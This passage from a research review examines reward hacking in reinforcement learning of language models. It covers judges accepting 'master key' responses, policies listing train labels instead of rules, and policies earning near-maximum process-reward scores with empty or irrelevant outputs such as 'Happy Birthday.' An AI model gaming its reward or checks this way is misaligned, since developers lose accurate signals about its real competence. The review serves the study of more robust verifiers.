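| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Every judge had the correct answer in its prompt. But a reference only protects against hacking if the verdict depends on it, and nothing ensures that a language model's verdict does. A larger model wasn't reliably safer, as the two Qwen judges show. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help either. Removing the question from the prompt helped a lot, perhaps because the judge can then do little except compare the response with the reference.

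Zhao and colleagues also trained more resistant judges. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judges accepted the master keys at most 0.2% of the time on the benchmark in the table, although none of the ten keys appeared in the added examples. On another benchmark, the larger of the two new judges still accepted some keys about 5% of the time.

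Training a judge to resist known tricks may leave it open to others. Gupta and Joshi's attack, which searches a judge's likely outputs for tokens that fool it, pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this as an upper bound, since more realistic additions to a response fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time and Qwen- and Gemma-based judges at most 23%. The best current judges may well do better, as o1 and Claude 4 already did on the simple keys.

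### Retraining the verifier during training

If the policy keeps finding new exploits, developers can keep updating the verifier. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a verifier for this purpose, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that takes in the question, the reference answer and the response. Access to the reference made it much more accurate than ordinary reward models. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, it was correct 89.4% of the time, while five reward models without the reference answer scored between 47% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

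A classifier that checks only the final answer against a reference can still be hacked. When the researchers kept the classifier fixed and used it to train Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 38.5% to 24.8%. Training with a rule-based program instead raised accuracy to 42.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B also collapsed. The paper reports a fall from 54.9% to 38.9%, but the five benchmark scores it lists for the collapsed model average only 29.2%. Around step 120, the classifier's scores jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy dropped.

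The Cooper method adds a second stage to each training step. It takes a rollout that the rule-based program accepts, which is very probably correct. A language model rewrites this rollout to end in a wrong answer, and the classifier is then trained to score the original above the rewritten version. With these updates, the classifier's average score stayed near 0.5 and neither policy collapsed. Llama reached 42.7% and Qwen reached 58.0%.

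Updating the verifier prevented the collapse here. But the plain program, which needs no training, had already brought the two models to 42.2% and 57.5%, so Cooper gained about half a percentage point over it. Cooper also depends on that program for its correct examples, so it can't be used for tasks where no program can recognise a correct answer.

### Passing the check without finding the rule

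A program can apply its test perfectly and still reward the wrong thing if the test covers only part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles about trains. The model sees a description of each train's cars and a label, eastbound or westbound, and has to find a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the checker applies the submitted rule to the trains and compares the results with the reference labels, instead of comparing the rule itself with a reference rule.

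A model can pass this check by listing each train's label (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on) without stating any rule. Some outputs looked like rules but only listed individual cars, for instance by defining eastbound trains as those that have car 0_1 or car 10_1.

To expose this, the researchers renamed every train and car and checked the same submission again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing and count a submission as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

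Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 368 times, GPT-5 mini 83 times at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 four times. Almost all of these cases were on the harder puzzles. GPT-5 mini never took it at low effort. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never took the shortcut. This conclusion is a little too strong, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models that did have such training, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, took 13, so the amount of training may matter as much as the type.

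Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and one with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original check's score kept rising while the renamed check's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

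The repaired verifier still checks only the submitted rule, not the reasoning that led to it. So better outcome checking can sometimes remove a hack without any process checking. It worked here because the researchers could name a property that every genuine rule has and every list lacks. Many tasks have no such convenient property.

### Does training amplify false positives or tolerate them?

Other experiments suggest that training can put up with a lot of verifier error. The theoretical case is simple. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference is

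$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO only compares rollouts with each other, so learning depends on $J$, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that as long as $J$ is positive, verifier errors mainly change how fast the policy learns, not where it ends up. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5, so it still favours correct answers.

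Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python problems with three unit tests each. They inverted every test result in a chosen share of GRPO groups. Qwen3 8B reached 89.0% with clean rewards. It ended within one point of that score with up to 20% of groups inverted, about two points below it with 30%, and substantially below it with 40%. The uncertainty is wide, though, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

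This tolerance is unsurprising. Inverting a group's rewards reverses the sign of all its advantages. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1 - 2p$ times its normal value, so with 20% of groups inverted the policy still gets 60% of the usual push in the right direction. Errors in individual rollouts seem to do more damage. When the researchers inverted the results of 10% of individual rollouts, the best score was about 86%, compared with 89% when they inverted 10% of whole groups and 90% with clean training.

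Random errors aren't always this mild. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with wrong rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with wrong rewards on only 30% of the questions, although $J$ was still 0.4.

In the group experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular wrong program earned reward reliably and the policy had nothing to exploit. They state that this doesn't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. They came closer to that case in another experiment, where they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%,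 while the judge's rewards kept rising. The researchers did only one run with each judge and didn't identify a specific exploit.

### Errors that repeat on one problem

A persistent error isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the same collection of Python problems, which has about three original tests per problem and about 105 extra tests generated by another project. A wrong program that passes the original tests passes them every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

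Models trained with the original tests received 8.4 points more reward during training than the other set. On held-out problems scored with the extra tests, the two sets differed by 0.2 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training. About 48% of these programs were actually wrong, and the rest failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests.

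Zhang also sampled from the models before any reinforcement learning and found mostly the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have kept rewarding these mistakes without making them more frequent. Two other small models showed no increase in such mistakes over 800 steps either, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or longer training could still give different results.

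### Errors that work everywhere

Egashira and colleagues found far worse effects when they altered an exact checker so that it also accepted any response containing a particular word. Their models had to calculate sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy reached 85.6% with the exact checker, but levelled off at 64.3% when the accepted word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

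The rest of each policy's output depended on which word it inserted. "Certainly" tends to open a normal worked solution, so that policy kept doing arithmetic. But once nearly every rollout earned full reward, the advantages vanished and learning stopped. The policy that inserted "Python" went on to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and because this was rewarded, it replaced the real arithmetic.

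The researchers measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage an exact checker would have given the outputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is common at the start and this average is negative, training tends to collapse. If the average is positive, accuracy tends to level off. A rare trigger with a negative average usually disappears, because learning the task makes it less common before it can spread.

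A checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how well training will work. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a set distance of the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the range by accepting errors on only one side. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

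Computing the reward with the exact checker on every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but runs that collapsed needed it on every second step.

### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues, whose small transformer did worse when all its problems shared one accepted wrong answer, offer an explanation that covers both Zhang's result and the collapses. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on a fraction $u$ of prompts, and the policy's pass rate is $V$ on every prompt. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its reward is $1 - V$ above average. Where the verifier rejects it, its reward is $V$ below average. If the policy gives this answer equally often on all prompts, and what it learns on one prompt carries over equally to the others, the net push is proportional to

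$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

At a pass rate of 60%, a trick that works on every prompt spreads, while one that works on only a quarter of them becomes less common. As the pass rate rises, a trick has to work on more prompts to keep spreading. In a real network, learning carries over unevenly between prompts, so $u$ has to be weighted by where the policy tends to give the wrong answer and how strongly the prompts influence one another. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing carried over, the share of problems accepting a wrong answer no longer mattered.

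This fits most of the evidence. The wrong programs in Zhang's study pass the tests of one particular problem, so $u$ is tiny. A master key, an opening brace or a list of labels works on a large share of prompts. The redrawn errors of Plesner and colleagues don't favour any fixed answer. However, the formula suggests that errors confined to one problem should fade, and Zhang mostly found that they held steady. Li and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and note that there are no estimates of $u$ for the earlier experiments.

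In their own small setting, they compared two repairs to the same verifier that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed the wrong answer that was accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that were each accepted on only one problem. After training, true accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second, and 38 points higher with a larger learning rate.

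## Does scoring every step help if the scorer is a learned model?

An answer check can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one, so researchers have tried scoring the reasoning as well. Most experiments have used process reward models (PRMs), which judge steps without a reference. Policies have hacked PRMs easily, often with outputs that contain hardly any steps. Researchers had hoped that hacking would be harder if the policy needed a series of convincing steps instead of one convincing answer.

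### The early results

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school math problems. Both led to about the same share of wrong answers, but getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier system to 3.4% in theirs.

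In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) moved on to competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels of individual steps and trained a PRM on them. A fixed model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the PRM picked one. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

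Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among samples, never to train the model that wrote them. Choosing still tests the PRM, because an exploit that the model writes once in a thousand samples would appear among 1,860 of them 84% of the time. This PRM therefore probably had no common exploit. But training against the PRM can make outputs common that the original model writes too rarely to appear in 1,860 samples.

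By January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek had tried PRMs in training and given up on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to tell whether a step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and human labelling doesn't scale. The researchers also found that learned scorers, whether of steps or whole outputs, lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining the scorer takes extra compute and complicates the process. They still thought PRMs were good at ranking finished answers. For training on mathematics and code, they used programs that check the result.

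### Near-perfect scores for wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three open PRMs in three increasingly demanding ways. Two of the models were the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. For these, the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to detect the first error, so they used the lowest step score. All scores run from 0 to 1.

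They began by editing existing solutions and scoring them again with the two larger PRMs. Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering a solution changed its score by at most 0.04 on average, so these PRMs no longer seem to favor longer solutions. Edits that made a solution invalid had less consistent effects. When the researchers changed the numbers in the question but left the solution alone, the score fell by 0.85 on average with the Qwen PRM and by only 0.45 with the Skywork PRM. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the scores by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively. For solutions paired with an unrelated question, the paper's text describes Skywork as the better detector, but its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen.

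Next, the researchers used the PRMs' gradients to search for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the small Skywork PRM, a 100-token string raised the average score of eight solutions not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. Such strings were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words like "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork PRM's scores rose by at most 0.07, and the Qwen PRM's by 0.02.

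Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

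The PRM that best resisted the token search thus gave the maximum score to an empty sentence. The search had to keep the flawed solution, so its worst step still set the score, but during training the policy could leave the flawed steps out. A scorer's resistance to one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to hacking in training.

The policy trained on the Skywork score did write long solutions. To find out what it had learned, the researchers had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They therefore attribute 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, to style. They call the remaining 57% content, but little of it can come from better mathematics, because accuracy had barely changed.

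A policy this small could gain little accuracy on AIME problems, however good the reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary answer checks on another set of competition problems, and it solved between 0% and 3.3% of an AIME test. So the low accuracy that Tiwari and colleagues found isn't evidence that the PRMs made the policy worse at mathematics. Their results do show that PRM scores can come close to the maximum when nearly every answer is wrong.

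### How each way of combining scores fails

A PRM returns one number per step, and the developer has to decide how to combine them. Suppose that an honest solution has five correct steps. The PRM gives four of them 0.9 but is less sure of the hardest one, which gets 0.6. Suppose also that it gives 0.95 to any trivial step, such as restating the question or announcing a plan. The common rules then give these rewards:

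| Output | Sum | Minimum | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution, 5 steps | 4.20 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| The same with 10 trivial steps added | 13.70 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 10 planning steps, no solution | 9.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| An opening sentence only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

None of the rules ranks the honest solution first. The PRM still judged every step correctly, because restating a question is not an error. An output can be free of errors without solving anything, and the policy controls how many steps it writes and how hard they are.

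In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the labels Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found a problem with standard reinforcement learning, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The PRM scored planning steps highly and gave faulty calculations negative scores, so training made planning more likely and calculating less likely. When asked to add three trigonometric fractions, a policy wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use, ending with an instruction to combine the results, but never calculated anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

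Their alternative, called PURE, uses the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. To approximate this, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i$$

At $T = 0.1$, the setting they used, the hard step in the honest solution above has 83% of the weight, so the policy gains very little by adding easy steps.

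This made training much more stable. With PRM scores alone, PURE reached an average of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with an answer check. But these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Later in the PRM run, at about step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. In such cases the policy had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. They attribute it to the PRM reading from left to right, which means its score for a step can't reflect whether anything follows.

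The policy can also change what counts as a step. PURE separates steps with blank lines. When the researchers tried a different baseline for the advantages that happened to penalise solutions with more steps, the policy stopped writing blank lines. The whole solution then counted as one step, so the PRM in effect became a scalar reward model.

Rewarding the average score across steps encourages a policy to pad its solutions. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with 14 billion parameters as the scorer, which judges each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one version of the reward, the share of steps judged correct counted for 40% and the verdict for 60%. The policy learned to split simple operations into smaller and smaller steps, so a problem about number bases that took 19 steps early in training later took 39. The verdict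 presumably kept the policy from stopping after an opening sentence, which would have earned full marks for its steps. Another version divided each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step then earned 1 in a one-step solution but only 0.1 in a ten-step solution, and the policy began to write entire solutions as a single step.

### A scorer that reads the whole solution

Cheng and colleagues suggested that a PRM that writes out its reasoning might avoid some of these failures. Rahman and colleagues built one that also sees the complete solution before giving its verdict. When that verdict was the only reward, the policy learned a different exploit. It gave a wrong answer to the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the question was how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small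 matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward of 1. Accuracy on competition problems dropped to nearly zero.

Rahman and colleagues compared three scorers fine-tuned from the same language model. One gave only a verdict, another judged each step first, and the third also explained each judgement. Policies trained against either step scorer reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, whereas training against the verdict-only scorer went smoothly until about step 400, then collapsed. This is a fairly direct comparison of scoring outputs and scoring steps without a reference, and scoring steps made the hacking start sooner. However, it is only one experiment, and the order could differ in other settings.

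A few format rules stopped the exploit by requiring the output to contain exactly one answer, with nothing after it. Under these rules, the scorer that explained its judgements gave the best results, averaging 41.1% on three benchmarks. The scorer that judged steps without explaining reached 34.0%, the verdict-only scorer 33.5%, and an ordinary check against reference answers 38%. So judging steps can improve the training signal, even though it didn't protect against hacking. The format rules worked because the researchers had seen the exploit and could describe it exactly, but these rules don't stop other kinds of exploits.

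### Do different labels or a retrained scorer help?

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs from the same language model on the same solutions. One learned from human labels of the steps, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that the language model itself assigned to each step being correct. They then trained three policies against each PRM with PURE's minimum rule, running each combination with three random seeds.

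The human-labelled PRM did worse. All three policies hacked it, two of them in fewer than 50 updates, and ended up writing almost nothing. A typical output was a pair of line breaks, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, two policies specialised in mathematics finished training without any sign of hacking. The third, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, started hacking after about 100 updates, but its outputs looked more sensible because it wrote one correct opening step before stopping. Asked for the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n - 7| = 3$, it set out the two cases, $2n - 7 = 3$ and $2n - 7 = -3$, without solving either. The PRM scored this 0.99.

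To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM with ordinary supervision on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. The near-empty outputs disappeared, and Qwen2.5-7B instead learned to write its whole solution as one long step. The type of hack therefore seems to depend mainly on the labels rather than on how the PRM learned from them. Writing everything in one step is the mildest of these hacks because the answer can still be right, but it leaves the PRM with no separate steps to score.

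Fresh labels help too, as they do for reward models that score whole outputs. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each step is an action, and the PRM estimates the chance that the agent will complete the task. Its training data come from playing the game many times and recording how often the agent succeeded after each action.

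When Choudhury trained an agent for too long against a process reward model (PRM) based on 10,000 games, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM's scores kept rising. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that they would start to disagree when the hacking began, but all their scores rose together. Choudhury got better results by stopping before the decline, playing new games with the improved agent and training a new PRM on the results. Over three such rounds, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. This method depends on the game reporting whether the agent succeeded, so the labels come from real outcomes rather than another learned scorer.

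### Adding some answer checks

Cheng and colleagues kept the PRM as the main reward and added an answer check for a tenth of the training problems. The average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.3% to 53.3%, and training was about as stable as with answer checks alone. Nearly all of this gain comes from AMC23, a small test on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other base models gained 2 and 3 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 4 points.

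Combining the PRM's scores with answer checks doesn't reliably prevent hacking either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in one run, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating repetitive solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words. Gadetsky and colleagues also tried answer checks on a tenth of the problems, but the checks didn't consistently improve accuracy or delay hacking, and in one case hacking came earlier with them.

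If the PRM score is added to the answer reward, a high enough PRM score can make up for a wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, avoids this by using only the answer check unless every rollout in a GRPO group is wrong. It uses the PRM for those groups, from which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every rollout wrong on 45.6% of the training problems.

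For those groups, VeriGate sums the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the rollout. It then subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation of the sums, which gives each step its own advantage. The researchers also tested parts of the method separately, with the following average benchmark scores for the smaller policy.

| Reward | Average accuracy, six benchmarks |
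|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, used only if every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores without the answer check | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the PRM's scores count. That change alone lifts the product of step scores from far below the answer check to slightly above it. VeriGate's full gain over the answer check is 3.0 points here and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The paper reports gains of about 20% and 12%, but it gets these figures by averaging relative improvements, so a few low-scoring benchmarks dominate them.

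Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if a policy shifts or rescales all the sums for a prompt by the same amount, and they present this as protection against hacking. The protection is limited because GRPO already cancels such changes when it scores whole outputs, and because padding doesn't affect all rollouts equally. If step scores are positive, a longer rollout still collects larger sums.

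Their better evidence comes from a second PRM that they didn't use in this training. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM it was trained on but 0.03 from the second one. For VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. VeriGate's policy had clearly adapted less to the quirks of one scorer. But both policies got under 2% of the answers right, so the higher score from the second PRM didn't come with more correct answers.

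### Step scores that cancel out

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, use the answer check on every problem and change the step scores so that they can't outweigh it. Their approach builds on reward shaping, an older technique that adds extra rewards to speed up learning. If $F_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$ and $\bar{F}$ is the average score over the rollout, the new score is

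$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

Four steps scored 1, 1, 1 and −1 have an average of 0.5. Subtracting that average gives new scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to zero. The new scores add up to zero for a rollout of any length, so the total reward is just the reward for the answer, and the policy that maximises it is the same as it would be without the PRM. Padding a solution or filling it with easy steps can't raise the total.

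The step scores can still speed up learning if the algorithm gives credit step by step, because a good step then gets more credit than a bad one in the same rollout. In ordinary GRPO, which gives the whole rollout one reward, the step scores would have no effect. The researchers also propose a second method that raises or lowers the step scores just enough that every correct solution to a problem gets a higher total than every wrong one.

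Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions, with each step already labelled as good or bad. When they simply added the step scores to the answer reward, about 30% of the solutions that tied for the highest total on their question were wrong, compared with none under either new method. They didn't train a model, so we don't yet know whether the methods prevent hacking in practice. A guarantee about the best possible policy doesn't cover the other policies that training may pass through or stop at.

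The guarantee also assumes the answer check is the true reward, so a wrong answer that passes the check earns as much reward as before. If no rollout finds the right answer, all the totals are equal, and an empty output scores as well as a serious attempt. VeriGate uses the PRM in exactly this case, which again lets the policy gain reward from steps that only look like progress.

Both methods limit the damage by giving a reference answer more authority than the PRM, but neither makes the PRM score steps more accurately. Scoring steps doesn't remove the exploit by itself, because a learned step scorer can overrate unfamiliar text just as a scalar reward model can. Even accurate step scores can reward a policy for avoiding the hard part of a problem. Detecting that avoidance requires independent information about what the solution should contain, which a reference trace can provide.

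## How does a verifier compare a solution with a reference trace, and what does that change?

A process verifier with a reference trace can measure how much of a trusted solution appears in the rollout. The score depends on what the verifier counts as a match and how it converts matches into a number.

### Four solutions with the same answer

Take the earlier problem of adding up the primes below 20, and suppose the reference trace has four steps:

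1. The primes below 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7.
2. 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17.
3. The primes between 10 and 20 are 11, 13, 17 and 19, which add up to 60.
4. 17 + 60 = 77.

The policy generates four rollouts, all ending in 77. Rollout A follows the reference. Rollout B contains a remark that this is a well-known sum, followed by the answer. Rollout C contains the four reference steps and eight trivial ones, such as restating the question. Rollout D adds the numbers from 2 to 19 to get 189, adds the non-primes among them (4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18) to get 112, and computes 189 − 112 = 77. D is a valid solution, but it shares only its last result with the reference.

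Let $m$ be the number of reference steps that a rollout matches, $n_{\text{ref}}$ the number of steps in the reference, and $n$ the number of steps in the rollout. Two simple scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{n_{\text{ref}}} \qquad\qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{ref}} + n}$$

Recall is the share of the reference that the rollout covers. $F_1$ also falls when the rollout contains steps that match nothing.

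| Rollout | Steps | Matched | Answer check | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the reference | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: jumps to the answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| C: pads the reference solution | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| D: takes a valid different route | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The answer check gives these rollouts the same reward, so if they form a GRPO group, every advantage is zero. Recall gives A and C an advantage of +1, and B and D an advantage of −1. It penalizes the guess, but it also penalizes a valid solution by the same amount and doesn't penalize the padding.

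Scoring with $F_1$ penalizes the padding in C, which gets −0.07 while A gets +1.65. But B, the guess, gets −0.64 and D, the valid alternative, gets −0.93, so the policy learns to avoid the valid alternative even more than the guess.

### Comparing the text of each step

The cheapest way to find matches is to compare text. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split an expert's solution into $N$ steps and turn it into $N - 1$ exercises. In exercise $k$, the policy sees the problem and the expert's first $k - 1$ steps, reasons privately, and then writes the next step. Its reward is

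$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the policy's step and the expert's step, and $M$ is the length of the text they share. To find $M$, a standard Python routine takes the longest stretch that appears in both steps, then looks for more matches on either side of it. Identical steps score 1, steps with nothing in common score 0, and badly formatted outputs get −1. The formula is $F_1$ again, applied to pieces of text instead of whole steps.

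A routine that compares characters can score a false step above a correct one, because similar text can contain different mathematics. If the expert's step is "2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17", the correct step "7 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 17" scores 0.67, while the false step "2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 18" scores 0.94.

The policy has little opportunity to guess or pad here, because it writes only one step at a time and a longer step increases $T$. It also has little opportunity to take another route, because the expert's earlier steps already follow one.

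Deng and colleagues leave the private reasoning unscored so that the policy can develop its own style. The expert's last step is never used as an exercise, and the reward doesn't check the final answer. Each exercise starts from correct work, so the policy gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on step exercises from 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 raised its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.6% to 27.6%. Training with an answer check instead gave 24.5%, and using the answer check after the step exercises gave 28.3%. Working step by step seems to help, since accuracy reached only 25.9% when the policy wrote a whole solution and the routine compared it with the whole reference. Nearly all of the gain also depended on discarding groups whose rewards barely differed, as accuracy was 24.7% without this filter.

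Exact text matters more when the steps are computer commands. Deng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 recorded sessions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed software bugs, comparing only the model's commands with Claude's. When told which files to edit, the model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 5.8% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, which other researchers trained from the same model by direct imitation, fixed 8.4%.

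### Counting matched steps

A judge can compare meaning instead of text. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and text using short reasoning notes. They write $S^*$ for the reference trace and $|S^*|$ for its number of steps. For each rollout, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads the reference and counts four things:

- $N_{\text{match}}$: the reference steps whose inference or intermediate result the rollout reproduces, even in different words.
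- $N_{\text{hall}}$: the matched steps that rely on invented values or unsupported claims.
- $N_{\text{eff}}$: the steps that help to reach the solution, whether or not the reference contains them.
- $N_{\text{deep}}$: the valid steps that go beyond the reference, such as checking a result.

The main part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{main}} = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.8 \, \dfrac{N_{\text{match}}}{|S^*|} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

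The training program then multiplies this by $1 - 0.5\, N_{\text{hall}}/N_{\text{match}}$, so the main reward halves if every matched step is unsupported. It also adds a bonus for covering the reference with useful steps:

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = 0.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{match}}}{|S^*|} \cdot \min\left( \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{|S^*|},\, 1 \right)$$

On problems with long reference traces, $N_{\text{deep}}$ can add up to 0.12 more. A small format reward favours short, well-formed notes.

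Recall therefore matters most when the answer is wrong, because it affects only the bonus when the answer is right. If the four rollouts above all meet the format rules, A and C earn 1.20, D earns 0.98 and B earns 0.92, excluding the format reward. If the judge also marks B's answer as unsupported, B's reward drops to 0.47. This scheme penalizes D's alternative route much less than plain recall does, although D still earns less than the padded solution.

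The problem is worse with longer references. If the reference has eight steps, a rollout that matches seven of them but ends in a wrong answer gets a reward of about 0.93. A correct solution that takes another route and matches only the last step gets about 0.94. Both figures leave out the small bonus for extra steps, but the reward clearly gives the correct solution little advantage.

The judge checks for invented claims only in matched steps, so all eight of C's extra steps could be false without lowering its reward. Likewise, nothing penalises an invented value where D departs from the reference.

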